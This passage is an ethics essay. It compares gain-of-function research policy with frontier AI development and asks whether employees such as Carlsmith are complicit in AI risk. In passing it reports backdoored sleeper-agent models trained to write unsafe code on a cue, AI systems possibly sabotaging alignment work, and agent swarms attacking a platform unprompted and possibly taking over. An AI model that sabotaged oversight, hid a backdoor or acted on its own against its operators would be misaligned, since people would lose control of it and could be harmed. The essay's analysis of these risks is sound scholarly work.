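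Selgelid did not think better risk estimates would settle the question, because people can agree on the odds and still disagree about how to weigh new knowledge against safety, or how much risk society should accept. He proposed eight considerations. Four concern the experiment itself, namely how important its question is, whether its likely benefits outweigh its risks, whether a safer study would do as well, and how far anyone could control the consequences of an accident. The others are fairness, democratic control, good evidence and acceptance abroad. The better a study does on all eight, the more acceptable it is, though none is a pass-or-fail test. Selgelid wanted governments to fund research that does as well on them as possible.

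That is a sensible account of what matters, but it doesn't tell officials what to do in hard cases. An experiment might address an important question in a well-run laboratory but have no support from the people it endangers. It would fall somewhere in the middle of the scale, and officials would still have to decide whether to fund it.

### The rules since 2017

The US Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause in December 2017. Under its new framework, a multidisciplinary panel reviewed proposals for research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department decided whether to fund them. The panel included a bioethicist, according to *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025). In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments, as reported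 in Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

A year later President Trump replaced this approach. His executive order of 5 May 2025 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within months. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs the NIH was still funding risky work.

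The United States Government (2026) finally issued the policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. Making a pathogen more transmissible is one of them. A single independent body must first review any project that might produce such an outcome but is not clearly banned. Researchers whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

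Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, which he has long opposed. Other scientists find the wording unclear. Lipsitch, who wanted stricter rules, said that in practice the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) feared that the policy would leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

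Much depends on instructions that the funding agencies have yet to issue. The policy gives them 120 days to issue them in one place and 180 in another. The NIH chose 120, which meant mid-November, and said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until its requirements were ready. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes that includes notices from mid-November 2026, still listed the NIH's instructions as pending.

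### The four conditions

Thomas Aquinas used the idea behind double effect in the thirteenth century to explain how a person could kill an attacker in self-defence without intending his death. Modern versions usually set four conditions for an act that has both a good and a bad effect:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the agent brings about the good one.
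4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard example of the doctrine compares two pilots. One bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby. The other bombs the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. The doctrine can excuse the first pilot but never the second, because the first pilot's plan would still have worked if every civilian had somehow survived, while the second's would have failed.

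The ferret studies pass the first condition on most views, since changing a virus is not wrong in itself. Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil in any light, and someone might say the same of a virus that could kill millions, though the virus, unlike the bomb, was not meant for killing and was supposed to stay in a freezer. A more serious worry is that putting the public at grave risk without asking is wrong whatever the purpose. Selgelid quotes David Relman, a microbiologist who called it unethical to endanger so many people and then consult only scientists. But if that objection is enough to fail the first condition, it also rules out a great deal of ordinary risk, so Relman's complaint is more useful as a question about who bears the risk.

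The virologists also meet the second and third conditions. They wanted to prevent pandemics, and their results came from sick ferrets, so they would have learned just as much if the virus never infected a person. A scientist who released the virus in a town to see how fast it spread would fail both conditions, because he would be using people's illness to get his results.

The researchers intended the virus to be dangerous, because they could have learned nothing from a strain that could not spread. The first pilot, by contrast, would happily use a bomb that harmed nobody outside the factory. Still, intending to make something dangerous is different from intending the harm it could do. An instructor who builds a live bomb to teach soldiers how to defuse it intends the bomb to be live, but he would be horrified if it went off.

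In a 2013 essay, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke examined how the doctrine applies to dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. If a terrorist copies the ferret studies, the harm results from his decision as well as the scientists', a complication absent from the case of the two pilots. The scientists easily pass the second condition because they don't intend the harm. They still bear responsibility, because they can foresee such a use and could have withheld the details. A pandemic started by a terrorist therefore raises different questions from one started by a torn glove, and the doctrine by itself offers little guidance on how to divide the blame between the terrorist and the scientists.

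The verdict then depends on the fourth condition, and the risk estimates lead to very different conclusions about it. Suppose that natural flu pandemics strike three times a century and kill 10 million people each time, or 300,000 a year on average. A laboratory expected to cause 2,000 deaths a year would have to reduce that toll by about 0.7% to save as many lives as it takes. One expected to cause 1.4 million could not do so even if it prevented every natural pandemic. On Fouchier's figure, almost any benefit would be enough. So people who accept the doctrine and agree about the virologists' motives can reach opposite verdicts about the same experiment, depending on which risk estimate they trust.

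### Safer ways to the same end

Even a large benefit does not justify a harm the agent could have avoided. If the first pilot could destroy the factory at night, when the neighbourhood is empty, the factory's importance would not excuse bombing it at noon. Many versions of the doctrine therefore require that the harm be necessary, either as a separate condition or as part of the fourth.

Lipsitch and Galvani took their test from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on humans that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The test requires an experiment to yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". The code protects volunteers, and they argued that it should apply even more strongly to people who never volunteered. They listed safer ways to study how flu adapts to humans, including computer models, tests on single proteins and comparisons of strains that have already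 infected people. They also pointed to work on a universal flu vaccine, which might make it unnecessary to guess the next strain. They conceded that a full understanding of how flu spreads would eventually require experiments on whole viruses. They preferred that those experiments use descendants of ordinary seasonal strains, to which many people already have some immunity.

Whether an experiment is necessary depends on its goal. American rules from 2013 allowed funding only if no safer method could answer "the same scientific question". If the question is whether H5N1 can become airborne among mammals, making it airborne may be the only way to answer conclusively, and the experiment would easily meet the rule. But if the goal is to save people from flu, the experiment has to be compared with better vaccines and faster reporting of outbreaks. The philosopher Nicholas Evans made a similar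 objection to the 2017 framework in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (2018), arguing that its rule about alternatives ignored that quite different experiments can promote the same values.

Evans and Lipsitch have the stronger argument. The virologists justified the danger by the lives they hoped to save, so it is fair to ask whether safer work would save as many. An experiment may be the only way to answer a scientist's question and still not be worth the risk of a pandemic.

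In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer added a requirement that soldiers not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to reduce the danger to them, even if that means accepting some danger themselves. The equivalent for virologists is accepting expense and delay. Some critics said that the ferret studies belonged in laboratories of the highest security level, and others objected that this would make the work slower and more expensive. By Walzer's standard that objection is weak, at least from the people doing the work, because the public would bear a risk to spare the researchers an expense.

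### Whether intentions matter

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the second and third conditions were a mistake. In a 1991 article she imagined a pilot who is ordered to bomb a place with both an arms factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend in dropping the bombs. In her view, he should consider the factory, the hospital and the likely results. T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argued that intentions usually matter when we assess how well a person has made a decision and what the act shows about his attitude to other people, but that they seldom determine whether the act was permissible.

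Defenders of the doctrine reply that the two pilots would behave differently if the circumstances changed. The pilot who wants civilians dead would go back to kill any survivors, while the other would be glad they escaped. Scanlon can accept this, since it makes intention a clue to what someone will do next, which is worth knowing about a pilot or a company. A deeper reply is that using people as tools is a special wrong. The pilot who wants civilians dead uses their deaths, which seems to many people worse than failing to spare them.

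The dispute makes very little difference to gain-of-function research. The virologists meet the conditions about intention, so both those who accept these conditions and those who reject them must decide whether the benefits justify the risk. The American policy of 2026 is close to Thomson's view. It bans research with a "substantial risk" of producing a more dangerous pathogen, as well as research that aims to produce one, and it makes no exception for scientists who mean well.

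### Applying the conditions to AI

Training an AI system is not wrong in itself, no AI company wants to kill anyone, and a catastrophe would not help a company cure diseases or earn money. But a developer would fail the third condition if he released a dangerous system in the hope that a small disaster would frighten governments into acting. However good his reasons, he would be using the victims as a warning to everyone else.

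Like the flu researchers, AI developers set out to build the dangerous capability. A company that wants a system to outperform human programmers cannot call the system's skill at breaking into computers a surprising side effect, since finding and repairing flaws takes much of the same skill. The connection is even closer with superintelligence, because the ability its makers want, to solve problems they can't, is also what people fear could let it outwit them.

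A developer may answer that capability alone harms nobody. The feared catastrophe also requires a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and alignment research is an attempt to prevent that. This is a fair answer to the charge that the developer intends the catastrophe. It is like a virologist's plan to study transmission in a strain too weak to make anyone seriously ill. But the virologist can weaken a strain before starting, whereas Anthropic, by Hubinger's account, has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A company that builds superintelligence without such a plan is building both the capability and the misaligned goals, though it intends only the capability.

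Some AI research resembles the ferret studies more closely. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well in most situations but to write unsafe code when they saw a particular cue. They wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the hidden behaviour, and in many cases it did not. They created the fault to study it, as Fouchier created an airborne virus. The experiment was easy to justify because the models were too weak to do much damage even if they had escaped, but the same experiment on a far more capable system would need a much stronger justification.

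Since AI developers meet the first three conditions, whether they may go ahead depends on proportion, necessity and who bears the risk, rather than on good intentions.

The founder's case on proportion is that she lowers the risk from others by 7 points, while her own system adds 5. If those figures are right, the benefit is larger than the harm, but she is less able than Fouchier was to know whether they are. He and his critics shared a set of accident records, and their risk estimates still differed by a factor of millions. She has no records of how superintelligent systems fail, and her estimate of what her rivals would do without her is partly a guess about their characters.

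The test of necessity makes more of a difference. Premise 4 of the risk-reduction argument let the founder take part even if safety research at a university would have lowered the risk further. Under this test, she may not add 5 points of risk herself if she could lower the total risk more without doing so.

A developer will say that nobody can learn to control advanced AI without building it. As with flu research, whether that is true depends on the aim. If the aim is to understand superintelligent systems, someone may eventually have to build one. If it is to cure diseases, specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, may be able to do much of what is needed. If it is to keep humanity safe, building the system has to be compared with studying weaker ones and with agreeing to stop. The developer cannot argue that the work is necessary because it serves the narrow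 aim of understanding such systems, and then justify its danger by the broader aims of curing diseases or keeping humanity safe.

Who bears the risk is a harder question for AI developers than for virologists. Selgelid counted it against an experiment if the danger falls on people unlikely to benefit, or if nobody would compensate them. He quotes the law professor Alta Charo, who said that the gains from gain-of-function research would go disproportionately to richer people and richer countries, which have better healthcare. An AI company's gains go first to its owners, staff and customers, while a catastrophe could reach people who have never used a computer. The founder can reply that those people also gain from the fall in total risk, if it is real. Walzer would then ask what she has given up to make them safer. A company that delays a profitable release to finish its tests has given up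 income for their safety, whereas one that shortens the tests to keep its release date has made them bear the added risk.

### Where the comparison fails

Governments can restrain virologists because they pay for much of the research. In 2014 the United States stopped the experiments it feared by withholding grants, without passing a law. AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, who have no duty to the public to ask whether the work is worth the risk. Even in virology, control through funding has limits. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, would take new legislation. The policy also leaves purely computational research alone, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved.

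Virologists are also used to outside review. Fouchier's institution approved the safety of his plans in advance, and an advisory board that did not employ him had a say in what he published. The arrangement was seriously flawed because the board saw his paper only after he had made the virus. The new policy requires members of the independent review body to have no conflicts of interest, and lets that body audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers say their work is not dangerous. A company that sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them has no comparable outside review.

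The two cases also differ in what happens after the work succeeds. Fouchier's virus was useful only as long as it stayed in the laboratory, so he and the public both had an interest in containing it. An AI company makes money by letting millions of people use its system, so containing the system completely would defeat the purpose of building it.

Flu researchers also compete to publish first, and Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, argue that American limits cannot bind other countries and may give hostile ones an opportunity. But no laboratory stood to earn billions by making the first airborne H5N1. In January 2012, leading flu researchers from several countries agreed to stop the experiments for 60 days while people debated them, and the pause lasted until February 2013. The researchers lost a year's work and perhaps a few papers. An AI company that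 stopped alone for a year could lose its customers and many of its researchers to competitors.

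## Working inside an AI company one thinks may cause catastrophe

Most people at an AI company can decide only whether to work there and on what; they have no power to stop the company. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, published a long explanation of his decision. Whether he is complicit is hard to judge because he agrees with much of what a critic would say about Anthropic.

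### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, where he eventually led a team studying how advanced AI might transform or endanger the world. Anthropic then hired him to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave.

Shortly before starting work at Anthropic, he wrote that the company had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

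He also thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could think of, and the work made him more pessimistic. Developers would have to get lucky, he wrote, or "get the AIs to solve the problem for us". They would be lucky if alignment turned out not to need rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, weaker AI systems would have to make those advances, while people found their work increasingly hard to check and some of the systems might be sabotaging it.

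He also did not think that medical cures and economic growth justified the danger. Even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learned more. The only viable justification he saw for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it anyway. He wrote that nobody in a wiser and better coordinated world would allow any company to try.

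### Why he joined

An AI company can do some useful things that outsiders cannot easily do. It can study the most capable models and publish the results, show the public when a model behaves alarmingly, and prove to competitors that stricter safety practices are workable. It can also call for regulation with the authority of a company that would have to obey it. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do such things, and that the value of doing them outweighed the harm it did by speeding up the AI race. He also felt worse about the future when he imagined the industry without Anthropic.

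This is the founder's comparison between the risk she removes from others and the risk she adds, applied to a real company. Carlsmith knew that it could mislead, because it depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. If its safety researchers were working for governments, universities and rival companies, they would still do much of the same good, and it might be spread more usefully. He granted that Anthropic already employs a worryingly large share of the people who work on AI safety, and that he was adding to the problem.

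He also distrusted any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would cripple the business. This reservation is important because a call for a halt, for example, would matter most when the company had the most to lose by it.

Carlsmith also questioned how much his own job could reduce the danger, since most of it may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, however well those are written. It is easy to write a rule telling an AI system not to take over the world, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligent system would follow it. He gave this objection some weight but still thought the job worth trying, partly because he would learn how AI companies work after years of writing about them from outside.

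### Doing good work for a harmful company

Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. He knew people at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and he thought some of them were right to be there.

In a footnote he sets out the main reason to doubt this. A new employee should expect, roughly, to make an institution better at whatever it already does, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. But one person's work can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. For example, a company of 1,000 people might raise the total risk of disaster by 1 percentage point. If each employee strengthens the company equally, a new researcher adds 0.001 points simply by being useful to it. If her safety work also removes 0.003 points, she lowers the total by 0.002 points.

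The logic is sound, but nobody can measure effects of a few thousandths of a point. The researcher would have to judge the value of her own work, and people are bad at that. Carlsmith accepts that the researcher should correct for bias and give weight to traditional rules of thumb.

He adds that some acts may be wrong even when they make things better overall, and that if many people reason as he does, perhaps he should choose as though he were choosing for all of them. He leaves both questions open in the footnote and relies on a strong intuition that several people he knows at AI companies, among them Evan Hubinger, are right to work there. If that intuition is reliable, a company's doing net harm is not sufficient reason to refuse a job there. But he knows and evidently respects these people, so he would find it hard to conclude that they were doing wrong.

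### Why the others continue

After Jacob Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, said that developers carry on because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals (LBC, *'They're gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Someone who thought the developers were wrong to carry on could give the same explanation. Of the two reasons, only the belief about rivals could justify continuing, since a wish for revenue does not make anyone safer.

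Hubinger's post partly defended his employer, Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the company "is trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said it was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Trying hard counts in a company's favour, but if its best efforts are not on track to solve alignment, the case for continuing has to rest on what its rivals would do.

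Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs Anthropic, is closer to the founder in the invented example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Recursive self-improvement and an incident that July had persuaded him that the industry must slow down. In the incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

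He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

In November, Amodei explained why he had gone into AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build it. He believed that a careful company could leave the world in less danger from AI than if it had never been founded, which is premise 3 of the risk-reduction argument. The company would publish safety methods that others could adopt, and its good practices would attract staff and customers, so rivals would have to copy them. He calls this the "Race to the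 Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". By September he believed that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. If time is worth that much, any time lost because Anthropic sped up the industry counts against the strategy. Amodei thinks the company's record vindicates the strategy overall. He mentions revenue it has given up, which shows restraint but does not measure how much the company sped up its rivals.

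Amodei and Carlsmith defend Anthropic on different grounds. Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Carlsmith thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building it safely, and rests his case on the existence of other developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why he is confident that he would notice if it could not. This objection is serious, because a promise to stop protects nobody unless someone can say what evidence would trigger it, preferably someone whose company would not lose by stopping. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the commercial race but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, especially when Amodei's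 company is winning.

### Whether racing helps the racer

If the case for continuing depends on rivals, it matters whether racing them makes sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it usually does not, even for the likely winner. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI faster than others, and they argue chiefly against the idea that the United States should race China.

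They begin by granting their opponents that AGI is possible soon, that whoever alone controls it could dominate the world, that it matters a great deal who that is, and that some rival is racing or will race. On these assumptions, people who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

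Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that those who justify racing leave out most of its dangers. Racing means sacrificing some safety for speed, and that could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm in several ways. These are independent, so a reader who doubts one may still believe another. The AI could escape control, or whoever controls it could use it to oppress everyone else. A rival that feared being dominated could start a war to prevent it. Rapid change could destabilise one part of society after another, or people could hand over more and more decisions to machines until they no longer had a say.

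The table shows how such drawbacks might change the choice. The third column has the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to illustrate the case for racing. The last column has invented payoffs that make racing less attractive, to reflect the danger of racing itself.

| What one side does | What its rival does | Payoff as racers see it | Payoff if racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
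| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |

In the third column, racing is better whatever the rival does (4 versus 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 versus 0 if it races). In the last column, racing is better only if the rival races. If the chance of that is *q*, holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, so holding back is better whenever *q* is below one half. If a race would end with an AI that destroyed both, the bottom payoff in the last column would fall to 0, and racing would never be the better choice there.

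The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are made up. The more important points are that a side that expects restraint should show it, and that each side can influence what the other expects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against a rival who is certain to race, but think such certainty implausible. They recommend international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. A year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung made a similar case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That weakens the argument for racing to beat authoritarian rivals, though it would not reassure a company whose closest competitors are other American companies.

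Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their arguments also undermine the claim that racing is morally right. That seems correct in most cases, since a race that is bad even for the winner is hard to justify to people who took no part in it.

Amodei could answer that Anthropic isn't racing in their sense. He says the Race to the Top is about setting an example, not finishing a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. But by his own account the strategy works best for a company at the front, and a company can stay there only by keeping up with its fastest rivals. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running both races and drawing others into them.

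Amodei's argument about timing is stronger. Alignment researchers may need capable models to study, so a pause that comes too early might teach them little. He compares alignment research during a pause in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, it was reasonable to keep building until the models were worth studying, but not to continue at the same pace afterwards. He no longer thinks that pace is reasonable.

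The argument against racing is less decisive for an employee than for a company or a government. Even if a company is foolish to race, a researcher there may do some good by making its systems safer. Whether she should help the company at all is a separate question.

### A rule without exceptions

Some critics think Carlsmith went wrong as soon as he began weighing harms against benefits. They say "Do not race toward extinction" is a rule that allows no exceptions, and they have good reasons for wanting it to be strict. A ban on torture is useful mainly when somebody has a plausible argument for torturing, because people don't need a rule to stop them from doing what they have no reason to do. Every company in the AI race has a plausible argument, and each justifies racing by pointing to the others. If "my rivals are worse" counts as an exception, every company can claim it and the rule stops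 none of them. A strict rule also makes sense because nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction.

Coxon's version of the objection allows a narrow exception. He called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch, and said trying to solve alignment at speed should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better course. Neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger claims anything like that confidence.

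It is hard to decide who breaks a strict rule. A rule against adding any risk of extinction would probably forbid much ordinary science. A rule against trying to build superintelligence without an adequate plan is more workable. It plainly covers a chief executive who does so and the researchers who train the models, but it less clearly covers someone who looks for faults in those models, just as a rule against reckless driving does not obviously forbid repairing a reckless driver's brakes.

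Carlsmith also replies on Anthropic's behalf that some other developers say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does. If all the developers reasoned alike, Anthropic could hold back and expect the rest to do the same. But because these developers' choices don't depend on Anthropic's, he doubts that it should act as though they did.

That argument counts against the idea that Anthropic should shut down alone. It is a weaker defense of Carlsmith's own decision to join, because the people most likely to reason as he does are other researchers who fear AI, many of whom already work at Anthropic. One of them cannot stop the company by refusing to work there, but if they all refused, they might slow it down considerably and alarm the public, or they might leave the same work to people who worry less. Carlsmith needed to ask what his own refusal would change and also which of these would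 happen if everyone like him refused.

### The option of working for a treaty

Carlsmith's other critics accept that people should weigh the results, but object that he compared too few options. He asked whether the world is better with Anthropic or without it, and whether he would do some good there. He could also have worked against all the companies at once by campaigning for an international treaty. He himself says the clear solution in principle is to ensure that nobody develops superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He is a respected writer on the subject, and one critic suggested that he could have been very effective as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. The necessity test in the doctrine of double effect supports this objection, because it depends on whether an equally good or better result was available without contributing to the danger.

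Carlsmith replies that a treaty would only gain time, and that somebody must use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He thinks people should work on both. He also doubts that outsiders are always better placed to promote restraint, since a company can share evidence of danger and support regulation credibly. Before he accepted the job, he made sure he could keep publishing his views on AI without Anthropic's approval, except when writing about his work there.

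This is a good defence of having some people on the inside, but it doesn't show that he should be one of them, since by his own admission Anthropic already has so many. He said much of his uncertainty was about what he might achieve elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that point, so readers can't tell whether he passed the test of necessity.

Staying at an AI company and calling for limits on the industry are more compatible than the critics suggest. A public statement in 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not, he said that he supported the right kind of global ban but wanted to think more about requiring public support, and that he might still sign. An employee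 who believes that his industry should not have the power it has can at least say so publicly, which is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

### Two theories of complicity

Even if Carlsmith is right that his own work does some good, he might still share the blame for any disaster Anthropic causes, or for the risk the company imposes in the meantime. Two theories of complicity explain how.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference to the fire, which killed about 25,000 people. Kutz argues that each airman is accountable for what they did together because he intentionally did his part in a shared plan, whether or not his own bombs changed anything. If blame depended on the difference each man made, hardly anyone would be to blame. Jonathan Glover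 used his example of the hundred bandits to argue that a tiny share of a harm still counts, whereas Kutz's argument doesn't require an airman to have caused any share of it.

On this theory, Carlsmith is accountable even if his own work reduces the danger, because Anthropic's staff share a plan to build and sell more capable AI. People who write the AI's rules, answer customers or look for the AI's faults all knowingly take part in that plan, even if they have private reservations.

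Kutz's theory fits AI less well than it fits the bombing of Dresden, because the plan there was to destroy the city, whereas Anthropic doesn't plan to cause a catastrophe. But its staff share in a project that they know exposes other people to danger, and it seems fair to hold them jointly accountable for that exposure. The theory also has trouble distinguishing one employee's responsibility from another's, because people can play very different parts in the same plan. Kutz accepts that they may therefore owe different things, but his basic principle doesn't determine how much each owes.

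Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, give a better account of this in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), which treats complicity as a matter of degree. How complicit a person is depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much she contributes to it, how freely she acts, and whether she knows, or should know, that she is contributing to a wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes her more blameworthy, but she can be complicit without sharing it.

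Lepora and Goodin distinguish being complicit from acting wrongly overall. One of their cases is the camps in Zaire to which more than a million Rwandans fled after the genocide of 1994. Some of the refugees had organised the killing. They controlled the camps and took some of the aid, which helped them regroup. Aid workers who stayed knowingly contributed to this, but they also kept sick people alive. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left within months, while other sections stayed longer. On Lepora and Goodin's view, those who stayed were complicit to some degree and may still have been right to stay.

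The same analysis applies to Carlsmith. Complicity requires an underlying wrong, and he comes close to naming one when he says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody. He knows what he is contributing to, because he has described it in print. Neither he nor the company aims to endanger people. On this theory he is somewhat complicit, and whether he was right to join depends on how much good he does that nobody could have done with less harm.

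### Four jobs compared

The answers to Lepora and Goodin's questions depend on the job. So does the advice from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people do good with their careers. Its 2023 review of whether to work at a leading AI company gave the overall recommendation "it's complicated".

| Job | Part in the company's plan | Contribution to the danger | Advice from 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
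| Training more capable models | Central | Direct and large | Avoid work that makes training large models more efficient, unless very confident that the company is a force for good |
| Alignment research | Makes models trustworthy enough to use | Mixed, and may be negative | Could mainly reduce risk |
| Sales | Pays for the next model | Indirect, with little to offset it | Somewhat likely to be harmful |
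| Policy | Shapes the rules the company works under | Depends on what the company lobbies for | Could mainly reduce risk |

Researchers who train more capable models, as Coxon did, have the hardest job to defend. Their work directly produces the abilities that people fear, and a company cannot easily withdraw a discovery once others have copied it. The review argued that, in general, faster progress leaves less time to prepare. It allowed for exceptions, since some advances make models more useful without making them more dangerous, and a junior employee may have almost no effect either way. A senior researcher who expects a catastrophe cannot claim to have so little effect. To justify her work, she has to believe that the company as a whole lowers the risk by more than she raises it.

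Alignment researchers can defend their work even if the company does net harm, because that work may counteract some of the harm. Hubinger's team, for instance, looks for ways Anthropic's safety methods could fail. But the line between safety research and work that improves AI is "extremely fuzzy", according to the review. Customers want a model that does what they ask, so a method that makes it more obedient also makes it easier to sell. Safety research may also reassure a company enough to release a system, or a regulator enough to allow it, when they would otherwise have held it back. If the reassurance is mistaken, the research has added to the danger. A researcher who has the standing to say that a model isn't ready, and who would say so, is therefore much easier to defend than one whose results can only support a release.

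Salespeople help earn the money that pays for training, though they may seem far removed from any catastrophe. The review's guess was that marketing, commercial and fundraising jobs tend to add to hype and speed. Salespeople also cannot use Carlsmith's defence of good work in a harmful company, because their work furthers the company's aims and is only as good as the company is. Many know little about alignment, and Lepora and Goodin would blame them less for what they could not be expected to know. They may also be easy to replace, which reduces the difference they make, though Kutz would say it doesn't reduce their accountability.

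The designer Andy Matuschak worried about helping much less directly than an AI company's employees do. In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), he asks whether building a reading tool on top of other people's AI models would make him party to the harm those models might do. He thought his direct effect would be negligible, but he expected younger designers to imitate him and investors to follow. He resolved to avoid hype and to raise the bar for sharing such work in public, which is roughly the opposite of what people who sell AI for a living have promised to do.

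Policy staff can do good or harm out of proportion to their numbers. Amodei's November essay calls for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, along with limits on self-improving AI and on the pace of development. An employee who helps pass such laws helps create the kind of restraint Carlsmith wants, which would also bind competitors. An employee who weakens them protects the company's freedom to impose the risk, and would be complicit even if she never worked on a model. Since outsiders see little of this work, a policy employee ought to check what the company asks for in private against what it says in public. One reader of Carlsmith's account complained that many Anthropic employees shared his fears but that the company's lobbying did not seem to reflect them.

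A reader of the 80,000 Hours review objected to the whole exercise, asking whether the organisation would also have advised people to join the Manhattan Project if Hans Bethe had just calculated a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere. 80,000 Hours answered that a careful AI project might greatly reduce the danger to humanity, whereas developing nuclear weapons was broadly harmful. But many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project also believed it would reduce a danger. The reader's objection is strongest against people who would have worked on the bomb itself. If the risk had been 10%, the project would have badly needed someone to check the calculation, provided that its leaders would have called off the test when he told them to.

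The review advised anyone who takes such a job to stay in touch with people outside the company, speak up when something seems wrong, and be ready to leave. It suggested having savings to last at least 6 to 12 months, and told people who are unusually sensitive to social pressure to stay away. Carlsmith made similar plans. He said he would admit his mistake and leave if he decided that joining had been wrong, and would consider it a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but did not say what would show that it had come. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague at Anthropic speaking only for himself, has been more specific. He said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear,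 his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act.

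## Resigning from AI companies in protest

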